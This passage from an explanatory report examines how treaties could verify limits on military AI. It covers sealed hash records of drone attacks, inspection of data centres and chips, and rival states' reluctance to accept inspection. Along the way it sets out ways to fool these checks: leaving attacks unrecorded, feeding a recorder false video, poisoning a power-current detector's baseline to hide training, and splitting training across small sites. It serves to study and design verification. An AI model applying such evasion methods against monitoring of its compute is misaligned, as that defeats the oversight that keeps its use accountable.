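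An international treaty organisation would register the weapons, check that the glass boxes worked, and collect their contents. It would not watch the fighting, but months later it could ask for the full record of an attack, chosen at random or because another state had raised suspicions about it. Altmann suggests waiting until the information no longer matters to the fighting, but probably not much longer than a year.

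The 2013 proposal exempts some automatic defences against incoming shells and missiles, because a person would react too slowly. The exemption covers only weapons that protect people and work under human supervision, and these weapons would still have to keep records.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose that a reusable drone fires a missile at a military truck on 3 March. All the details are invented.

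| Time | What happens | What the boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05.0 | The operator marks the truck on her screen | The army's recorder saves the video, her actions and the officers' codes |
| 14:03:20.0 | She gives the command to fire | The station's glass box notes the time |
| 14:03:20.3 | The station's glass box seals the record | It stores the hash of the record with the time of the command |
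| 14:03:20.6 | The station sends this identifier to the drone | The drone's glass box stores a copy |
| 14:03:21.4 | The missile leaves the drone | The drone's glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's data |
| 2 May | Inspectors visit the base | The treaty organisation copies the contents of both glass boxes |
| 9 September | The organisation asks for the full record | The army hands over the station's record and the drone's data |

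In September, the inspectors compute new hashes from the files and compare them with the ones they collected in May. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the files since 3 March. The inspectors then watch the video and check that the operator gave the command 1.4 seconds before the launch. The identifier in the drone's glass box also shows that this drone was in contact with this station.

Suppose the video had shown a child beside the truck, and an officer had edited her out in April. The edited video's hash would differ completely from the one in the glass box. To replace the stored hash, the officer would have to tamper with both the station's glass box and the copy on the drone. After the May visit, he would also have to break into the treaty organisation's files.

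Other discrepancies would point to other kinds of cheating, but most could also have an innocent cause.

| What inspectors find | What may have happened | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A launch with no earlier command from any station | The drone fired on its own | Enemy fire destroyed the station before anyone copied its data |
| A command timed after the launch | Somebody added the command to cover up an autonomous attack | The two clocks disagreed |
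| No identifier in the drone's glass box | The drone was not in contact with the station | Jamming blocked the message |
| A hash that does not match the record | Somebody altered the record | The file was damaged in storage |
| A matching record with no command in it | The drone fired on its own, and the army kept an honest record | A fault in the console failed to log the command |

In this example, a clock error of a second and a half would make the launch appear to come before the command, and jamming can disrupt the satellite signals that many drones use to keep time. A treaty would need to specify how closely the clocks must agree, and investigators would need to treat very small gaps between recorded times with caution.

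A single hash would also force the army to reveal either the whole record or nothing, because inspectors need the complete file to compute the hash. If the glass box hashed the video, the commands and the officers' codes separately, the army could prove that the operator gave an order without showing the video. The box would have to add random digits to short items, such as an officer's code, before hashing them, or inspectors could find the code by trying every possibility.

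A state might try to prepare two records with the same hash, so that it could later choose which one to show. For SHA-256, the function in the Genesis example, this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts without a mathematical shortcut, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. But mathematicians have found shortcuts for some older hash functions, and Russia and the United States may not trust each other's standards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a design for exchanging secret data on nuclear weapons, proposes computing one hash with each country's function. That would also work here, because a forger would need two records whose hashes match under both functions.

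### What a matching hash does not prove

A matching hash shows only that the record has not changed since the glass box sealed it, so a record that was false from the start would still match. An army could feed the box a false video of an operator at work while a program ran the drone. It would have to produce the video before the box sealed the record, so it could not wait to see whether the attack went wrong, but it could prepare the software to make it in advance.

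The drone's own record makes faking the video harder, because the false video would have to agree with it. The independence of the boxes matters even more. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes a comparison with flight recorders, which investigators trust because someone other than the airline builds and seals them and an independent investigator opens them. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents keep, applies a similar test and does not count a log as checkable by outsiders if only the system that wrote it has signed it. A glass box that the army alone built and installed would fail that test, even if its design was public.

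The hash also does not prove that the operator used any judgement. In the example, she had 15 seconds between marking the truck and firing, less than the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name Lavender supplied. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. The hash cannot show whether the commander had that information, but the full record would help, because an investigator could see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it.

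A program might also press the button for her. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a file-signing tool that could make this harder. The tool computes a file's hash and lets a secure chip sign it only after checking that a live person is present. Adapted to a control station, it could provide evidence that somebody was there, though that person might be bored or under orders to approve everything.

The largest gap is that the army may not have recorded every attack. If 2% of its attacks were not recorded in the glass boxes, inspectors who chose cases from the treaty organisation's files would never find one of them, however many they checked. They would need to start from attacks they had learned about from witnesses, satellite images or wreckage, and ask the army for the matching records. If they checked fifty such attacks, chosen at random, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one unrecorded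 attack, the same chance of detection that nuclear inspectors had when they checked fifty containers.

Gubrud thinks rigorous checks on suspected cases would be enough to deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. That is plausible where outsiders can reach the site of an attack or see it from space, but much less so in a closed province where the army also controls the phone network.

### One-way drones, jamming and mass production

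Many attack drones destroy themselves and their recordings when they hit the target. Altmann suggests that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This preserves the data but removes much of the benefit of a second box, since all the evidence is then in one place under one crew's control.

The station's record also depends on the radio link at the moment when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it. Some drones let the pilot lock on to a target and then continue without a link for the last few hundred metres. The record would end with the pilot's command, and inspectors could not tell from it whether the drone hit the truck the pilot selected or switched to a bus. They would have to compare the last images with the place where the drone hit. Drones that trail an optical fibre avoid this problem because jamming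 does not affect the fibre.

A treaty could forbid a drone from firing until it had received the identifier from the station. The glass box would then prevent unauthorised attacks as well as record authorised ones. But an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming it, so few armies would agree. If the treaty instead allowed attacks without the identifier, an army could blame jamming whenever the identifier was missing.

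The number of drones has also grown greatly since 2013. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's production at 10 million drones a year and its target at 20 million. By October, deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Not all of these drones carry weapons.

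The treaty organisation could manage the glass box files even at this scale. If 10 million drones each made one attack in a year, it would receive about 27,000 entries a day. Each entry would contain two hashes and two times, so a year's entries would take up less than a gigabyte. A little over twenty analysts could examine one attack in a thousand if each attack took one analyst half a day.

Visiting the control stations would be harder. If each station launched 100 drones a year, Ukraine would need 100,000 stations. If one team could visit 1,000 stations a year, inspecting them all annually would take 100 teams. The treaty organisation would have to rely on inspecting a sample of stations and on the remote downloads that Altmann suggests for more frequent access.

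Random sampling would make advance inspection more manageable. Inspectors would need to examine about 2,300 drones, however large the fleet, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one forbidden drone if one in a thousand is forbidden. But armies use up small drones quickly, so models with different software might have replaced many of the sampled drones by the time the inspectors finished.

Altmann considers the cost of the glass boxes negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is reasonable for a large aircraft with missiles but less certain for small drones, since even the interceptors that one Ukrainian foundation buys cost under $2,000 each, as Powers notes. A box on each control station would be much cheaper than one on every drone.

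Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). A drone that flies for hours towards coordinates a person entered before launch may have no operator at the moment of impact. A rule requiring a human command just before each attack would forbid such a strike, even though a person chose the target. Negotiators could instead treat the launch order as the command and require a record of the coordinates.

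### Evidence from the wreckage

Even without the owner's help, investigators can sometimes learn how a drone chose its target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage, with object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* calls the attack the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

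The evidence is stronger than in the disputed Libyan case of 2020 because the investigators had the software. But they work for a country at war with Russia, and the presence of recognition software does not by itself prove that the drone flew without an operator. Under the glass box scheme, Russia could have produced a sealed record of a human command if one existed. Gubrud and Altmann expected states to value this chance to refute false accusations.

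Kallenborn argues that investigators should make more use of wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly operated autonomously, and flight logs, images and parts can provide further clues. Behaviour in the air can also suggest autonomy, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting to events together. But drones that only follow a programmed route can look similar. Altmann would use such signs to decide which attacks the treaty organisation should investigate.

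The great advantage of this method is that a violator cannot refuse it. But it works only when somebody recovers enough of the drone. Armies can also encrypt their drones' software or make the drones destroy it, and they have a good reason to do so after Zaporizhzhia.

### Newer designs

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would build the check into the drone's computer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor that could report how an AI chip is used or enforce rules on its use. In a drone, the processor might show that an attack requires a human decision. If it enforces that rule, the guarantee also covers the drone's future behaviour, whereas the army can switch off mere reports at any moment.

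Aarne and Petrie call the military version speculative. Nobody knows how to translate most arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from replacing the processor in wartime. A chip may not be able to detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

Their ideas about trust would also be useful for glass boxes. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device.

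*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same series, applies the glass box principle to AI chips. The hardware stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments, and the owner later gives auditors the full data to compare with the hashes. The owner could keep the logs and release them only after an incident, as an airline does with a flight recorder.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent design for armed forces. Officers would write a mission's limits, such as its area, duration and permitted targets, as rules that a chip in the drone could apply. The chip would block any action outside those limits, even without a radio link, and the drone's authority would lapse when it reached them. For some kinds of attack, several named officers would each have to approve through separate systems, similar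 to the two keys of the Thor missiles. The system would record every decision and could also include a full black-box recorder.

The design is still only a proposal. Blycha and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional exercise in which an unarmed rescue drone flies through mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The design also has a different aim from the glass box scheme. A drone that attacks any permitted target within limits set before launch would satisfy its officers' rules, but it would break a treaty that requires a person to order each attack. The army also writes the limits, so the chip would enforce unlawful limits as reliably as lawful ones.

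### Choosing between the schemes

| | Open zones and checkpoint | Glass boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Code and wiring of the weapon-release system, checkpoint and control station | Hashes and times, plus full records of the attacks they investigate |
| When they check | Before use, and at later visits | Months after an attack |
| What they can establish | Whether software could fire the weapon on the day of the visit | Whether a person ordered a particular attack |
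| Easiest way to cheat | Change the software or wiring afterwards | Leave an attack unrecorded, or feed the box false data |

Glass boxes reveal less about how a weapon works, so armies would probably find them easier to accept. A thief who stole the treaty organisation's files could still learn from the times how often each control station attacked, so Gubrud and Altmann go a little too far when they write that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true only of the hashes. An army that sent its codes every day might reveal the pace of an offensive, so it would want to delay them.

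Checkpoints are better where a single autonomous attack could be disastrous, because a finding months later would come too late to prevent the deaths. For software that changes every few weeks, glass boxes are better, because the record of an attack remains valid after the drone's software is updated. A treaty could use both, with checkpoints on large, expensive drones and glass boxes on the control stations for small ones.

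Glass boxes are clearly better than checkpoints for dealing with unlawful attacks. If a pilot deliberately fired at a hospital, which a checkpoint cannot prevent, the glass box's record would identify the pilot and the commander and show what they could see. But investigators would get the record only if the treaty let them use it to investigate unlawful attacks, as well as to check whether a human ordered the attack.

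Either scheme could indirectly make repression harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that machines will let would-be dictators do without soldiers' cooperation. If every attack requires an operator with a personal key, a dictator still needs many willing operators. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that hardware guarantees could help protect civilian control of a largely automated army. A government that has already seized power can remove the boxes and expel the inspectors, so the schemes would mainly help before a takeover.

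The 2013 treaty proposal covers every use of force by a robotic weapon under a state's control, including non-lethal force, so it would apply to a police drone that fired tear gas at protesters. Altmann's 2024 version covers only attacks in armed conflict.

Neither scheme would prevent aggression, since a person can order every attack in an illegal invasion. The schemes also would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender, which have no firing circuit to inspect and can run on servers far from any weapon.

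## Checking the data centres that train and run military models

Software like Lavender still has to run on a computer, and the largest models usually need a data centre. Developers train them on thousands of specialised chips, and even a medium-sized model needs more than one chip to answer quickly, according to Harack and colleagues. Armed forces increasingly want models of this kind. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, in which AI takes in and organises information from across the battlefield so that commanders can decide faster.

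Researchers call the chips and data centres that train and run AI models "compute". Inspectors can count chips more easily than programs, which anyone can copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

However, the count would initially miss many chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but by one estimate smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates that to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. A treaty with inspectors in both countries might work better than export controls, but its inspectors would also have to find the chips already smuggled in.

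### Why data centres rate higher than weapons

The 2025 study by Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford, asks which AI agreements states could verify. It deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions:

- developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
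- treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The study then rates six examples of agreements.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
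| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons rate so low mainly because an inspection would reveal too much of their design, and inspectors would have to repeat it on every drone of the same type. Even a weapon's location can be worth keeping secret.

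A data centre stays in one place, and inspectors can attach devices to its cables without taking its chips apart. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, because the devices don't need the newest manufacturing methods. Building new security features into the chips would take years, and each side would have to trust the manufacturer, since nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

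The ratings are the researchers' judgements, made on the assumption that governments want an agreement. The "yes" for data centres is more convincing for a company's data centre than for an army's. The researchers doubt whether states would agree to a record of every byte that passes through military hardware, so a military data centre probably belongs between the last two rows.

### Following one claim about a targeting model

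The study's main design would let a state prove that its computers followed agreed rules without showing anyone the work. This requires a trustworthy record of what the computers did. One possible source is "confidential computing", a feature some leading chips already have, which keeps data private during processing and can confirm which code is running. Alternatively, devices on the network cables could compute hashes of all the data passing through. The two governments would also build a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, to compare the full records with the hashes.

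Suppose that two rivals agree to use only approved models to recommend targets, and one army declares that its data centre ran version 7 of its model throughout March. With devices on the cables, the check could go like this:

1. Before March, the army sends version 7 to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. Tests run on it there, and only two things leave the building: a pass and the model's hash.
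2. Engineers from both sides inspect the army's data centre. They confirm that every cable passes through a recording device, and they leave equipment that would reveal tampering.
3. The devices hash the model as the army loads it, and then hash every request and every answer. The rival receives the hashes and the army keeps the originals.
4. In June the rival picks some of the hashes at random. In March the army could not have known which requests its rival would choose.
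5. The army sends the originals to the neutral data centre, which checks them against the hashes and runs version 7 again on the same requests.
6. The facility reports whether the answers match. The rival never sees the targets, the maps or the model.

For a simple rule like this one, Harack and colleagues suggest that the army might only need to declare the model's hash and the chips' identity numbers in advance.

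Large models often give slightly different answers when rerun on the same request, partly because of how chips divide up the arithmetic. According to the study, exact repetition is difficult but possible.

As in nuclear inspections, random checks would catch frequent violations more easily than rare ones. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. But if the army used an unapproved model for only 20 requests in a million, perhaps for its most controversial strikes, the same checks would have about a 6% chance of catching any of them. The rival would do better to ask for records from the hours before a suspicious strike.

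Inspectors may eventually be able to check a mathematical proof instead of rerunning the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that each answer came from it. In 2025 Harack and colleagues considered proofs of this type too slow for large-scale use, but said dramatic progress could make them the most practical method for many questions. Inspectors would still have to account for the other chips in the building, because a proof that the approved model produced an answer would not reveal a second, unapproved model running on them.

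A match in June would also not show whether officers had considered the advice properly or had told version 7 to accept very weak evidence. The tests could cover abuse of the model's instructions if the treaty extended them to its standing instructions, because the army would have had to preserve those too.

### Who would trust the neutral data centre

Nothing would enter or leave the neutral data centre without the agreement of both governments. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if it feared an attack. A building full of rival armies' models would be a very attractive target for spies. Harack and colleagues admit that some of the centre's security problems have no publicly known solution, and they treat its feasibility as a major open question for the field.

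Software would do most of the checking because, as an article in Lawfare points out, both sides can inspect a program in full and make sure it keeps nothing it doesn't need, whereas a human inspector may remember a secret for life. If a dispute required human judgement, the most extreme option in the Oxford study is for an assessor to see the data and then live and work in isolation for years. The assessor would send out only a yes or no, possibly by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. This would probably be unworkable in most cases, according to the study.

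Cankaya and colleagues avoid one of the hardest problems, building a chip that two rivals both trust, by having each side rely on its own computers. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, copy the light in the fibre-optic cables, so the owner can see every hash that goes to the rival and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also resets the timing of the data and rewrites some of the labels, because an operator could hide messages in either.

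Nobody has reported building the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would prevent results from leaving through the cables unrecorded, but it would not stop a secret computation. That is still useful for a targeting model, because nobody outside the data centre can act on a list of targets until they receive it. Guards would also have to stop officers from carrying the list out on a memory card.

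A related design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) may suit an army better than a neutral site abroad, because confidential data would not leave the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form. Engineers could add the verification equipment to existing data centres, in principle with off-the-shelf parts, but only if both sides could guard and inspect the buildings.

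### Six layers of evidence, or a visit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification rather than relying on one design. It draws on existing research and interviews with 18 experts, and its scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that declared work matches the owner's description and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres.

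| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did; trusted computers rerun samples | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
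| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues expect each complete layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, with the others as insurance. That insurance depends on the layers failing independently. If each of the six had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. But a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and perhaps its rivals' recruitment of spies. If these three layers, which all depend on people, succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 76%. Military staff may be especially hard to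 persuade to talk, because they already face prison for revealing secrets.

The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the three technical layers could probably be cheated until researchers had made substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly found that international proposals rely on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) also described mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

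The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects powerful AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions, so it wants governments to be able to stop them soon. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at MIRI, agree that most verification methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, no existing chip can report its own location securely enough to defeat a determined state, but inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, inspectors could start almost immediately.

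Another of their proposals needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers but not the enormous flow of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together.

MIRI's argument works well for checking how many chips a building contains and whether they are switched on, but less well for the claim about version 7. A visitor who counts chips cannot see which model they are running, and the slow connection would not stop a targeting model from answering requests. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post reviewing recent research, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites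 to check. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. A company might survive a shutdown, but an army at war would not accept one, so limits on military models depend more on those unfinished tools than a pause on civilian training does.

### A test on a single chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one of the sensor methods on an Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of its electric current. The chip was declared to be either running a trained model or idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of this permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar, and then tried to hide training from it in five ways.

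In a day of continuous monitoring, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and some missed more than half of the training that operators disguised in unfamiliar ways.

A faulty recording of permitted work can make the detector unreliable. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle time, which would at least tell inspectors that something was wrong. Secretly adding training to the recording was much worse. Mixing 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of secret training. The detector gave no sign of the fault and still recognised ordinary training when Kimpson tested it. Inspectors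 would therefore have to control the chip while they made the recording.

The model in the test had only 168 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not let the operator adapt to the detector. The test's single false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each chip raised one every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, since a large training run needs them all.

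The detector could help catch an army that uses hidden training to turn an approved model into an unapproved one, but it was not designed to tell version 7 of a model from version 8. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in first checking that chips only run permitted models and leaving checks on training for later. She warns against relying entirely on this approach. Checks on training are probably harder, but they would let some training continue. This matters particularly to armies because a recognition model that nobody may retrain will gradually get worse as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage.

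### Limits on computing power for military AI

Fujimoto and Benz propose a limit only on the computing power used for military AI. Limits on all large models are controversial because they could slow civilian research, threaten privacy and concentrate power. A military limit would avoid most of these problems.

The proposal depends on an untested hypothesis that compute is more closely tied to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to investigate how compute affects abilities in autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the link proves strong, they would build tamper-resistant equipment to monitor military compute in participating countries.

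The hypothesis is plausible for strategic planning, where armies want large general models, but it looks weak for finding targets. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that compute thresholds miss narrow models built for one military purpose, which can do that job better than a much larger general model. A program that scores people as suspected militants probably needs far less computing than a chatbot, so a threshold high enough to cover only chatbots would not protect its victims.

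It is also unclear which compute would count as military. *Mind the Gap* describes companies that adapt commercial models with military data. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a general model and an army uses 10²⁴ to adapt it. A limit that counted only the army's operations would miss 99% of the computation. Counting all of it would regulate the civilian model too, which the proposal is meant to avoid. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar concern about governments that use nominally civilian chips for military purposes. They suggest that monitoring all civilian compute could resolve it, though they think many states would be satisfied with what their intelligence agencies could find.

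Fujimoto and Benz present the idea as a research question and want human oversight to continue until states agree on which abilities to prohibit. For now, a military compute limit would make sense mainly as a way to slow the largest planning models, and it would not replace rules on how armies choose targets.

### What the inspectors would miss

Data-centre inspectors would mostly miss small models that run on the drone itself. They could still check the training if it took place in a large data centre, which is why Harack and colleagues separate the development of a weapon's model from its installation and use. But a simple recognition model needs only a few chips, so it could be trained elsewhere.

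Openly released models are a bigger problem. An army could download one and run it on gaming graphics cards, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Harack and colleagues reply that a treaty could cover the most powerful cards or limit what they can do with AI. Excluding gaming cards would make a treaty much easier to carry out but would leave a good deal of AI work unregulated, at least at first.

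A government might also divide a forbidden project among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. The chips that smugglers reportedly took into China in two years would fill 90 such sites. They propose monitoring even fairly small data centres and securing the chip supply so that fewer chips go missing. Baker and colleagues also list whistleblowers and intelligence agencies among the ways to find hidden sites, but they deliberately leave smaller projects alone to protect privacy and innovation, and those projects could easily include a secret targeting model.

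Any threshold based on chips will also become outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that required 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years. MIRI accepts that states will have to widen the definition of AI compute as algorithms improve. Harack and colleagues assume rapid progress. Their design depends less on a threshold because it identifies which model ran and tests that model directly, but the design would still have to cover more and more small data centres.

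Classified sites are the hardest to check, since an army may refuse to reveal even where its computers are. The Oxford study suggests putting military chips in a shipping container. Engineers from both sides would inspect the contents and seal them in with monitoring equipment, and the army could move the container anywhere. The equipment would keep reporting through the army's own network, which would hide the location. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for another inspection.

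According to the study, its proposal has drawbacks. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out a container's position from the moment its sensors registered the shock. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk. The army would also need spare chips, since broken ones would either stay broken or require a trip back to the inspectors.

States could also agree to run models in containers but train them only in large data centres at known locations. If the treaty collapsed, a rival could bomb the training sites but would struggle to find the containers, so it would gain less by striking first. Harack and colleagues call the whole proposal highly speculative, and an army would still have to let its rival's engineers examine the hardware before it hides the container.

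## Whether rival states would accept inspection, and what follows a breach

A government that lets its rival's engineers inspect its computers could show them how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this danger the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

### The openness that inspection requires

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to build fewer weapons. A common explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. If inspection did no harm, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was, because enough inspectors would catch any violation at once.

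But inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty, such as where the air defences are or who guards the president. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack using what it has learned. Suppose a rival wants a 40% chance of detecting a violation, while the inspected army believes any inspection giving more than a 30% chance would expose its air defences. The two sides cannot agree, even if both would have kept the deal. A better instrument could make a deal possible by detecting more while revealing less, as the neutron detector did for Soviet missiles.

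States can do without inspectors if they can see enough from outside with spies and satellites. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain objected to inspection because the Admiralty feared that visitors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

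Iraq in the 1990s is a harsher example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to revive them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that had hidden the programmes, because that office also protected his life. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the conflict between openness and security. That is probably too confident, since the United States had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998, but the case shows how a state without banned weapons can seem to be hiding them.

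The superpowers overcame the problem in the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. It later asked for permanent access to a single missile plant. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader, can make an agreement with its enemies possible.

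Several designs for checking military AI are meant to make inspection less revealing. Glass boxes give outsiders only hashes until they investigate an attack, and the neutral data centre would report only whether a model had passed. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that would report only whether states were complying. Both sides would have to believe that spies could not infiltrate it, and after Iraq many governments would doubt that.

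### How drones, targeting software and data centres compare

Some technologies make this conflict much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate 24 of them on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Close inspection is riskier when the technology is widely used, because someone who visits a factory to look for armed drones will also see the motors, batteries and radios that go into other products.

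Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone" for arms control. They list five: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they count there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The first four rows of the table follow their ratings. The last two apply the same test to targeting software and data centres.

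| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is it widely used? | Prospects for a verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Good |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Fair, with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Fair, with intelligence or restricted visits |
| Drones | No | Yes | Very poor |
| Targeting software | No | Yes, if it runs on a general model | Very poor |
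| Large data centres | They can see the building but not the work | Yes | Poor, unless instruments reveal nothing except compliance |

The rating for drones is too broad. A jet-powered combat drone is easy to tell apart from a hobbyist's quadcopter, but a treaty on autonomous weapons has to distinguish between two military uses, remote control and autonomy. That distinction is no easier to make for the combat drone than for the quadcopter. Targeting software built for one army has fewer civilian counterparts than a chatbot, but its owner has even more reason to hide it.

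The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for warheads and spacecraft. By the 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets left from well-known launch centres, and the two sides agreed on limits. (Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better satellites, and both changes probably helped.) Satellites themselves became harder to classify once a spacecraft could dock with one either to repair it or to wreck it, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

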